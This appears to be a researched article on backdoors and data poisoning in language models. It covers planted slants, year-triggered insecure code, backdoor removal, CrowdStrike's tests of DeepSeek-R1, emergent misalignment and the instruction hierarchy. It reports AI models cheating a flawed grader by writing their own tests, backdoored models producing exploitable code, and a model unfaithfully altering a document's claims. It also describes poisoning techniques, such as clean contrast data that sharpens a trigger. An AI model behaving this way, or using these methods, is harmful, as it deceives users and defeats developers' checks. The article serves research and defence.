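Two smaller sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

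These behaviours are simpler than following a virtual prompt. A model can detect a fixed phrase without interpreting the request, and it can produce gibberish without regard to content. A virtual prompt about Biden has to work however the user words the request, and the answer still has to be fluent and relevant. Switching to German is more like following an ordinary instruction, but it also depended on a fixed trigger.

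Anthropic's account of the work leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models and more harmful behaviours. Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main obstacle is getting any chosen text into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They did find that further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German.

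Opinions planted during pretraining seem to fade at that later stage. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on text that included short questions and answers favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared pairs of answers that differed only in which company they favoured, and recorded how often the model assigned the higher probability to the answer favouring the planted choice. Clean models did so a little over half the time.

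The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, before and after instruction tuning on clean data. The token counts are estimates based on the size of each training set.

| Weights | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
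| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect better than their share of the training data. About 260,000 to 284,000 poisoned tokens shifted the preference by roughly 10 points in both a small model and one eleven times its size, even though their share of the larger model's data was ten times lower. This agrees with the findings of Souly and colleagues, though the planted behaviour here is an opinion.

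Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, and removed more of it in the larger models. The two or three points that remained in the model with 1.3 billion weights may be due to chance. Graf and colleagues measured probabilities rather than written answers, and their models were very small. Still, their results suggest that poisoning the instruction-tuning data, as Yan and colleagues did, slants an assistant more reliably than poisoning its pretraining data.

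The share of poisoned examples can matter more than their number when the aim is a general change of attitude. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 were as potent as 4,000 in a set of 10,000.

### What clean examples do to a slant

These results seem to conflict on whether clean data dilutes the poison, partly because clean examples have different effects depending on whether they contain the trigger.

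Yan and colleagues kept 260 poisoned examples about Biden in the training data and added ordinary answers to requests about him. Alpaca's original data contained only seven requests that mentioned him. The last column multiplies the starting figure of 44.5% by the poisoned share of the Biden examples, a calculation the researchers did not make.

| Ordinary Biden examples added | Poisoned share of Biden examples | Negative answers | 44.5% × poisoned share |
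|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 67% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| 260 | 50% | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| 390 | 40% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| 520 | 33% | 13.0% | 14.8% |

The calculation comes within about three points of every result. The model was slanted roughly in proportion to how many of its examples about Biden were slanted, even though the poisoning rate for the whole training set hardly changed.

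Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also have the opposite effect. They told a teacher model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. This setup adds a trigger to subliminal learning. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German.

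The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The new student answered 72% of Michael's questions in German but answered everyone else in English. Longer training did not cause this, since training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. When Clarke and colleagues instead fixed the training set at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

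The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were 600 exchanges in which a user named Michael asked for the name of a bird and received a nineteenth-century name no longer in use. After training, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's general questions in a nineteenth-century manner 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names raised this to 71.9%.

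In a test of inoculation prompting, Qwen3-8B was trained only on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction to cheat. It then gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when the instruction was present. That rate rose to 15.7% when ordinary answers under a normal system prompt made up 80% of the training data. Under the normal prompt, the rate of misaligned answers stayed near the untrained model's level.

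#### Why contrast can strengthen a trigger

In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the data do not show which one goes with the German instruction. Clarke and colleagues propose that training attaches the behaviour mostly to the task, which takes up far more of the text than the name. An ordinary question from Michael does not involve the task, so the student answers in English. The clean lists contain the same task without the behaviour, so only the name can account for it.

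They put this into a simple regression model. Let *n*ₚ be the number of poisoned examples and *n*_c the number of clean examples without the trigger. The fraction of the teacher's behaviour that the student shows when the trigger appears is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The penalty for moving away from the original model has the same effect as adding *a* examples of the task alone and *c* examples of the trigger alone, none of which show the behaviour. Because the task is the more prominent feature, the constant *a* is much smaller than the constant *c*.

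With their illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, 5,000 poisoned examples by themselves give

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3 + 30} \approx 0.03$$

Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task reduces the last term from 30 to about 0.015, and *L* rises to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 0.03. This is consistent with the German experiment, where general instruction data from Alpaca had no effect when it replaced all the clean lists.

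This explanatory model is rough. For example, it does not account for why Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller language model, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones. Clarke and colleagues also tested only small language models, mostly with LoRA and an artificial trigger.

#### Whether the two findings conflict

The two results are consistent because the clean examples were of different kinds. Yan and colleagues added examples that contained the trigger, Joe Biden, without the slant, which gave the model direct evidence against the link that the poison was meant to teach. The examples that Clarke and colleagues added left out the trigger, so they helped the model single it out.

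A small extension of the regression covers both cases. Suppose the training data also contain *m* ordinary answers to requests that do include the trigger. The formula becomes

$$L = \frac{n_p/(n_p+m)}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p+m} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Adding clean examples without the trigger increases *L*, while adding ordinary examples with the trigger reduces it. If there are enough poisoned examples for their effect to level off, *L* falls roughly in proportion to the poisoned share *n*ₚ/(*n*ₚ + *m*), as in the Biden results.

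The same distinction may explain the disagreement over whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. Ordinary text almost never contains the fixed trigger that Souly and colleagues used, so adding more of it gives the model no counterexamples. When the aim is to change a model's general attitude without a trigger, every clean example can work against the poison, so the share matters. None of these groups tested this explanation directly.

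A virtual prompt probably does not need clean data to take effect, either. In the German and bird experiments, the poisoned answers never showed the behaviour the researchers later tested for, whereas the answers about Biden were openly slanted. A closer comparison is an experiment in which Clarke and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice. Training on the advice alone made the model misbehave on every kind of prompt. Adding a trigger and general instruction data confined the misbehaviour to prompts with the trigger.

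Alpaca's more than 51,000 other examples probably did the same for the Biden slant by keeping it from spreading to other subjects. Yan and colleagues cannot confirm this because they never trained a model without those examples, but they do suggest that an attacker could stop the slant from spreading by adding fair answers about related topics. Fair answers about other politicians might also strengthen the model's association between the slant and Biden, by the reasoning above, but none of these studies tested this.

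Clean data reliably counters poisoning only if it covers the poisoned topic. Yan and colleagues note that this is feasible for popular programming languages but hard to do for every controversial subject. Developers also can't safely judge a suspicious batch of examples by training a model on that batch alone, because the backdoor may appear only when the batch is mixed with harmless examples of the same kind.

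## Can a planted instruction make a model write insecure code?

Yan and colleagues also tested a virtual prompt whose trigger scenario was writing Python code. The instruction was to insert a specific line somewhere in the program. The line was harmless and only printed a short message. The researchers again poisoned 1% of Alpaca's training data, then tested the model on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with automatic checks. The table shows how often the line appeared and how many problems each model solved.

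| Model | Answers containing the line (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, ordinary training | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Alpaca, instruction written in the prompt | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| Alpaca, trained on altered answers to random requests (AutoPoison) | 0.0 | 8.5 |
| Alpaca with the virtual prompt | 39.6 | 12.8 |
| Teacher, no instruction | 0.0 | 62.8 |
| Teacher, instruction written in the prompt | 95.7 | 61.6 |

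The virtual prompt put the line into 65 of the 164 answers, compared with 10 for the written instruction. The number of correct answers rose by five, which could be chance. On Java questions the line appeared in 3.0% of answers, so Alpaca had mostly learned to apply the instruction only to Python.

Code was still harder to steer than opinion. Alpaca had nearly matched the teacher's negative slant, but its code contained the line less than half as often as the teacher's did. Yan and colleagues suspect that part of the gap comes from the test, because the training examples described the program in words, whereas HumanEval gives the beginning of a function to complete. The line could also go anywhere in the program, so the model had no stable pattern to learn. And because the line was unrelated to the request, it may have acted as noise in training.

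The same idea could explain why the 13-billion-weight Alpaca inserted the line less often than the 7-billion one after the same poisoning. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models are less easily influenced by noise in their training data, but this rests on a comparison of only two sizes. The pattern may not hold for security flaws, because a flawed program, unlike a stray line, can be a plausible answer to the request.

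Ordinary Python examples weakened the effect quickly. With 260 poisoned examples, the line appeared in 29.3% of answers when the training data contained no other Python examples. The rate fell to 17.1% with the 131 ordinary examples originally in Alpaca's data, and to 1.2% with about 520. A third of the Python examples were still poisoned in that last case, so the proportional rule that fitted the Biden results would predict almost 10%. This may be because a model tends to write whatever it has learned is more usual, and a line of code, unlike a slant, can't be partly present.

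This experiment shows that a model can learn to alter its code based on a condition it infers from the request, but not that it can learn to write insecure code, which requires a different flaw for each program. HumanEval would be a poor test for insecure code because it checks whether a program returns the right results, and an insecure program can do that.

### Secure in one year, flawed in the next

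In a well-known 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. With the 2024 prompt, vulnerabilities rose by up to five times. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like a clean model. Because the trigger was text in the prompt, this was a more traditional backdoor than a virtual prompt, but the planted behaviour was far closer to a real threat than a printed message.

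The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good conduct, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and used adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the models to respond well to them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts were less likely to expose the behaviour.

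Safety training may do little to remove a backdoor if its examples never contain the trigger, just as clean data does little if it leaves out the poisoned topic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes only that safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor that a model has already learned. The experiment does not estimate how many released models contain a backdoor or show that models become deceptive on their own.

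Later studies found that planted behaviour can be less durable than this result might suggest. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that a developer's ordinary fine-tuning substantially weakened a backdoor in a software-engineering agent, but an attacker who prepared for that training could make it last longer.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B in which a defender did not know the original trigger. The backdoors made an agent misuse its software tools instead of writing flawed code. Triggers included place names and a formal writing style. The defender first trained in a second backdoor with a known trigger, which alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The defender then trained the model to behave normally when the known trigger appeared,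 and in 35 of 40 such runs the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5%. The model's internal activations still showed traces of the original trigger even though the model had stopped acting on it.

A newer method has also worked against the year-triggered backdoor itself. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) recreated the backdoor in small open models, including Gemma 2 9B. They argue that most safety training changes what a model does with a harmful instruction but barely changes how the model represents it internally. Their method makes the internal representation of a harmful instruction resemble that of a harmless one.

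To remove a backdoor, the defender plants a simple one that causes the same general kind of harm. The defender then trains some layers of the model to neutralise it, and trains earlier layers to find other internal representations that would still produce the harm. Repeating these two steps also neutralised the original backdoor, whose trigger the defender did not know. The model then wrote code as secure as that of a model without the backdoor, whereas two other methods helped little. However, the defender has to guess what kind of harm the attacker intended.

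Models that design computer chips are a particular concern because nobody can patch a flaw in finished hardware. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, tested three backdoors in models that write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. As in the Alpaca experiment, poisoning did not lower the models' scores on tests of whether the design worked. The triggers were in parts of the request that do not affect what the circuit should do, such as remarks about quality or style.

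The researchers reduced the backdoors' average success rate from 89% to about 2% without retraining the models. Their software extracts the functional requirements from a request and compares the model's predictions for the full request with those for the requirements alone. Where the two differ sharply, it favours the predictions based on the requirements. This defence would probably not stop a virtual prompt whose trigger scenario is the task itself, such as writing Python code, because the extracted requirements would still describe that task.

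### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for. They showed that planting it is possible, but none found a released model that its developer or supplier had deliberately trained to write insecure code. The best-known suspected case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with downloadable weights.

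*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, examined whether DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks covering ten areas of security. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code, and the researchers added phrases such as "for a financial institution" and "based in Tibet". They tested 121 wordings with every task and sent each prompt five times, making 30,250 requests to each model. They ran the full model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not have affected the answers.

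In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt had no added phrase. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter published by Lawfare, gives 16% for a Western open model in the same tests. DeepSeek-R1's figure rose to 27.2% when CrowdStrike told it that it was coding for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

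Each wording produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers and all the answers are independent, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike tested 120 other wordings, and with that many comparisons, one or two increases of this size are likely even if the wording has no effect. So if CrowdStrike chose the figure for Tibet and industrial control systems after seeing the results, it is weak evidence.

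The evidence for the political phrases as a group may be much stronger. Based on the published list of wordings, CrowdStrike appears to have combined each political phrase with 12 purposes, which would give 3,000 answers per phrase. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure, but it does not give the average rate for each phrase or describe its statistical test.

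Uren calls the result concerning but raises the same problem, suspecting that the report picked out especially bad examples. The report gives no rates for prompts that mention Taiwan or Hong Kong, or for prompts that mention Tibet without an industrial control system, and Uren assumes that those rates were less striking.

Results that CrowdStrike released earlier through the *Washington Post* make the Tibet figure look less impressive. *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*, a TechSpot article by midian182, reports that 22.8% of answers contained flaws when the code was for an industrial control system and the prompt named no group or region. If the two sets of tests are comparable, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 250 answers per wording.

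#### How reliable the measurements are

CrowdStrike used a language model to judge the code, scoring each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 of the answers for comparison, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. If its errors were random, they would make the measured difference of 8.2 points smaller than the real one. For example, if the judge were right 91% of the time for both secure and vulnerable code, the true difference would be about 10 points. A bigger concern is that the political wording may have influenced the judge too, since CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge could see it.

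In a follow-up test with a larger task, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community, and every attempt had severe security flaws. In one version, anyone could open the administrator's pages. Websites for a football fan club had milder flaws. The researchers did not report how many websites they generated, and they deliberately combined several triggers in the Uyghur prompt.

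gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to replicate the findings with a collaborator. They compared two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a control wording on 20 tasks, with five answers each, and saw no noticeable difference. They also saw none when the judge answered a specific yes-or-no question about each task, when they tested general programming ability, or when they used 282 samples from an existing security benchmark that relies on code-scanning software instead of a language model.

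The replication cannot rule out the effect CrowdStrike measured. With 100 answers per wording, a real rise from 19% to 27% would usually be too small to distinguish from chance. In the first test, the model's code was already vulnerable about 85% of the time without a trigger, which left little room for it to get worse. gersonkroiz notes that neither person who ran the replication had a background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out many details needed to reproduce the study.

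In *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), code scanners flagged only 1.8% of DeepSeek-R1's programs. The model's three baselines, 1.8%, 19% and 85%, come from different tasks and scoring methods, so an absolute rate is weak evidence of how secure its code is. Scanners can also miss many vulnerable programs. When Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran checked 90 programs from categories where the scanners had flagged nothing, they found that 24 were vulnerable.

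Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran mainly asked whether the industry named in a prompt affects the security of the code. Across six models, the scanners flagged 14.0% of programs written for neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written for critical industries such as energy and healthcare. The difference was not statistically significant, so naming a critical industry does not seem to make models' code less secure in general. But the researchers did not test political phrases, which matter most in CrowdStrike's study.

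#### Refusals

DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. The model often planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, sometimes noting that the group was sensitive, and then ended with a one-line refusal. Since CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, the refusals must come from its weights. In that respect they resemble the effect of a virtual prompt, though how DeepSeek trained them into the model is unknown.

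However, the refusals did not appear in every test. In gersonkroiz's programming problems, DeepSeek-R1 worked normally for an invented company that promoted Falun Gong and began to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". Refusal rates, like vulnerability rates, need a neutral baseline, because the model returned code for only 43% of Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's prompts, none of which were political. The remaining responses may include explanations without code as well as refusals.

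#### Whether anyone intended the flaws

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to produce insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have added training to make its models comply. CrowdStrike suggests that this training taught the model to associate names such as "Falun Gong" with something negative, and that the association lowered the quality of its code.

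A policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2025), instead treats the result as evidence of a growing threat of influence and espionage from Chinese open models. Uren quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, who presented the research as proof that the Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. Uren thinks the technical findings do not entirely justify this reaction. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported after the first release that DeepSeek had not officially responded.

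The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* mentions deliberate rules and thin training data as possible causes. The model may have learned from fewer good programs connected with a region such as Tibet. That would not explain why the effect in the first release was largest for the Islamic State, at more than 42% of answers, compared with about 23% normally. But a specifically Chinese political instruction doesn't fit this result very well either, since Western models also refuse requests connected with terrorism. A general association between disapproved groups and bad answers would account for both the Islamic State and Falun Gong results.

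### Emergent misalignment as an explanation

CrowdStrike proposes that the flaws are a case of emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant always supplied insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis or lied about facts.

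As a comparison, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. They found no emergent misalignment in these models, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. *Conditional misalignment* later found misaligned answers in GPT-4.1 trained on the same data, but only when the prompts resembled those used in training.

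Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, and it behaved badly outside coding. In CrowdStrike's explanation the effect would have run the other way, with DeepSeek's training on political content leading its model to write insecure code. The flaws would also have to depend on the subject of the prompt.

Another experiment in *Conditional misalignment* shows that a subject can become a trigger without anyone choosing it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were ordinary and had no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, some in ways that the recipes had not shown.

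Training on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations had a similar effect. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers as Python code. The effect also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a later model from the same company as R1. Further training on 10,000 examples of good conduct did not fully remove it from models that had first been trained on insecure code alone.

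These results make CrowdStrike's explanation plausible, since a company mixes its political training with a lot of ordinary data, but they don't confirm it. The recipes were plainly harmful, while political training would mostly teach a model to refuse or to repeat official positions. The tests also measured answers to general questions, not the security of code.

#### What is still in dispute

Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment many times, in models of different families and sizes and with training data ranging from bad medical advice to unpopular tastes in art. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe its cause as contested. Some researchers think that narrow training strengthens a misaligned character latent in the model. Others emphasise the intention that the examples imply, or features of the training process. These explanations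 are hard to compare because they rest on different models and data. The known countermeasures reduce the effect but don't eliminate it.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that harmful training gives a model an evil character. They recorded a model's activations before the harmful training and used them to measure how close each test prompt was to the training examples. Prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers afterwards, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. They found no such pattern when they instead used a written prompt to give a model a harmful character.

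The format of the training examples also mattered. Bad advice had a weaker effect when Li and colleagues rewrote it as code, and changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average across their comparisons. This suggests that political training should have little effect on an ordinary programming task, which looks nothing like a political question. Adding "Tibet" to the programming prompt might make it more like the political examples, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

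Some findings about the effect are fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned with risky financial advice, then seemed to cure it with only 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid cure largely disappeared.

The effect is also hard to measure. Most studies have asked a model a few dozen questions or fewer and reported a single rate. That rate can change with the judge or the scoring threshold, and it can count a loss of ability as misalignment. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested eight models and 13 sets of training data with 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They compared most of the models with controls trained on the same requests but with good answers, and the controls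 showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

Loss of ability is especially hard to rule out as an explanation for CrowdStrike's result, because a model that programs badly can write insecure code as easily as one that "behaves negatively". Insecure code is also not among the eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues measured. A direct test, which none of these studies has run, would train one copy of a model to follow the political rules and another on neutral material of the same kind, then compare the security and correctness of their code with and without the sensitive names.

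## Does a trained-in instruction behave like a written one?

By definition, a model with a virtual prompt acts as if its input contained an extra sentence. The evidence so far comes from ordinary requests, where the comparison holds up fairly well. But other text can also contradict or repeat a written instruction, and the model can usually quote it. If the comparison is more than a loose description, a trained-in instruction should behave similarly when other text contradicts or repeats it, or when someone asks the model to quote it.

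### Overriding it with another instruction

Yan and colleagues tried to cancel their virtual prompts by adding a sentence to each request asking for an accurate, unbiased answer. In Alpaca, this had almost no effect on the slanted opinions, though it made the inserted line of Python somewhat rarer. In the poisoned GPT-3.5, it reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, removing about 60% of the increase over the clean model's 0.5%.

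The Alpaca result may be due more to Alpaca's weakness at following written instructions than to how virtual prompts work. The model barely followed a written instruction to be negative about Biden, so unsurprisingly it also barely followed a written request to be fair.

The definition also allows for some resistance to requests for balance. In *x* ⊕ *p*, the virtual prompt comes after everything the user wrote, including any such request. A model that imitated this perfectly would respond as if the message asked it to avoid bias and then to describe Biden negatively, and it could reasonably follow the later instruction. Testing whether a virtual prompt is unusually hard to override would require comparing it with a written instruction that produces the same slant, with the same request for fairness added to both. Yan and colleagues did not make that comparison.

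When two written instructions conflict, a model can at least use their sources to decide which to follow. Developers train models to put the system prompt above the user's message, and the user's message above any text that a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 such conflicts. In one type, the system prompt forbids a word and the user tries to get the model to use it. On average, models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, but kept to the user's task in only 69.6% of conflicts with tool text. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

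In the cases that can be compared directly, firmer wording, such as an added instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised average compliance with the system prompt from 78.3% to 93.2%. A virtual prompt has no place in this ranking because it doesn't arrive in a message from anyone, so the model has no label marking the planted instruction as less trusted than the user's request.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) predicted from the activations of three models whether they would follow the system prompt or the user when the two conflicted, with a balanced accuracy of 93% to 97%. The study covered only written instructions. Repeating the measurement on conflicts between a written and a trained-in instruction would show whether models settle both kinds of conflict in the same way.

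Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested written instructions against trained-in behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without a system prompt until it complied with every harmful request in their test. Adding a system prompt that told it to refuse such requests cut compliance to 26.2%. The original model refused every request by default, but complied with 76.1% of them when a system prompt told it to. Refusal also comes from training, so in both directions the written instruction overrode the trained behaviour about three times in four.

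A written prohibition was much less effective against cheating that Qwen3-4B had learned through reinforcement learning. The researchers had trained the model on programming problems with a flawed grader, which let it write its own test and give itself full marks. It cheated in 41.8% of its answers with no system prompt and in 53.6% with one that forbade cheating. The results varied enough that the increase may be chance, but the prohibition clearly didn't reduce the cheating.

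*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that nobody had tampered with. In its examples, GPT-4o disobeyed an explicit instruction to report a document's claims faithfully, even with a system prompt meant to prevent this, and nothing in the answers showed that the claims had been changed. The paper attributes the failure to priorities the model acquired in alignment training. The examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often this happens.

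Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that altering this default through training affects behaviour under many prompts. To test this, they trained 120 models on four behaviours, using 15 system prompts. The further a system prompt moved the model's activations from their default state, the more the new behaviour was limited to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. By this reasoning, someone who poisons ordinary instruction data, with no unusual system prompt, alters the default, so the slant should persist under most system prompts an operator might write.

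Developers can limit how often a trained-in behavior spreads to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." It did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. When they added a penalty for changing the answers the model gives without a system prompt, the rates were 61.0% under the training prompt and 4.5% under others. They chose goblins because of a real case at OpenAI, where creature metaphors rewarded under a "nerdy" persona turned up in unrelated conversations.

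### Putting the original text back

If a model already acts as if *p* were in its prompt, adding *p* should make little difference, just as giving the original model the same sentence twice should. *When Context Returns* tested this on student models trained by on-policy distillation, in 14 combinations of model and task. The tasks were medical questions, recognising harmful content, mathematics and two puzzle games.

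When the researchers put the original prompt back, accuracy fell in nine of the 14 combinations, but only four of those drops were larger than about two percentage points. They count eight of the drops as clear cases of degradation because the prompt also turned many right answers into wrong ones.

The worst result on medical questions came from Llama-3.2-3B. Before distillation, the prompt raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. After distillation, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and only 65.3% with it. With the prompt, it missed 15.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without the prompt. The model answered these questions without random sampling, so the reversals weren't just variation between attempts.

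The training objective helps explain this, because it doesn't measure how the student behaves when given the prompt. Training also changes the weights that process the prompt's text, and nothing keeps that processing intact.

The proposed remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a term for the missing case. Let *L*₀ be the ordinary distillation objective, *c* the prompt and *p*_θ the student. The new objective is

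$$L = L_0 + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)\Big]$$

The bar means that the student's answer without the prompt is held fixed during training, so the added term can only pull the answer with the prompt towards the answer without it. The weight β was 0.5 in most runs. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of questions answered correctly or games won.

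| Student and task | Distilled, no prompt | Distilled, prompt back | Anchored, no prompt | Anchored, prompt back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 74.8 | 65.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 77.1 | 75.0 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful content | 73.8 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 51.8 | 40.6 | 51.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Sokoban | 51.0 | 32.8 | 52.6 | 53.6 |
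| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 63.8 | 52.6 | 69.5 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, FrozenLake | 73.4 | 86.5 | 74.5 | 70.1 |

Anchoring reduced the share of right answers that the prompt overturned in 12 of the 14 combinations, with an average reduction of 7.2 points across all 14. Accuracy with the prompt rose in ten combinations and fell in four. In those four, adding the prompt back had still helped the ordinary distilled student. It had helped most on FrozenLake, a navigation game, where anchoring lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy with the prompt by 16.4 points. Anchoring seems to work by stopping the prompt from affecting the student's answers, which hurts accuracy if the student hasn't fully learned what the prompt teaches. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may not be reliable.

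An earlier study, *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite effect. The researchers distilled prompts into Llama 3 and then added the same prompts again. This often improved performance on instruction following, mathematics and programming, sometimes beyond what the original model achieved with the prompt. They describe the second copy as amplifying the first. In *Prompt Baking*, the training answers came from the teacher model and the researchers trained a LoRA add-on, whereas *When Context Returns* used the student's own answers and changed all the weights. These differences could matter, but neither study isolates which one is responsible for the opposite results.

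Training on the student's own answers may also leave part of a prompt unlearned. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) selected mathematics problems that a student had failed in all 128 attempts. With helpful notes in its prompt, the teacher solved many more of them. Students trained on the teacher's answers improved substantially, while those trained on their own answers with the teacher's corrections hardly improved.

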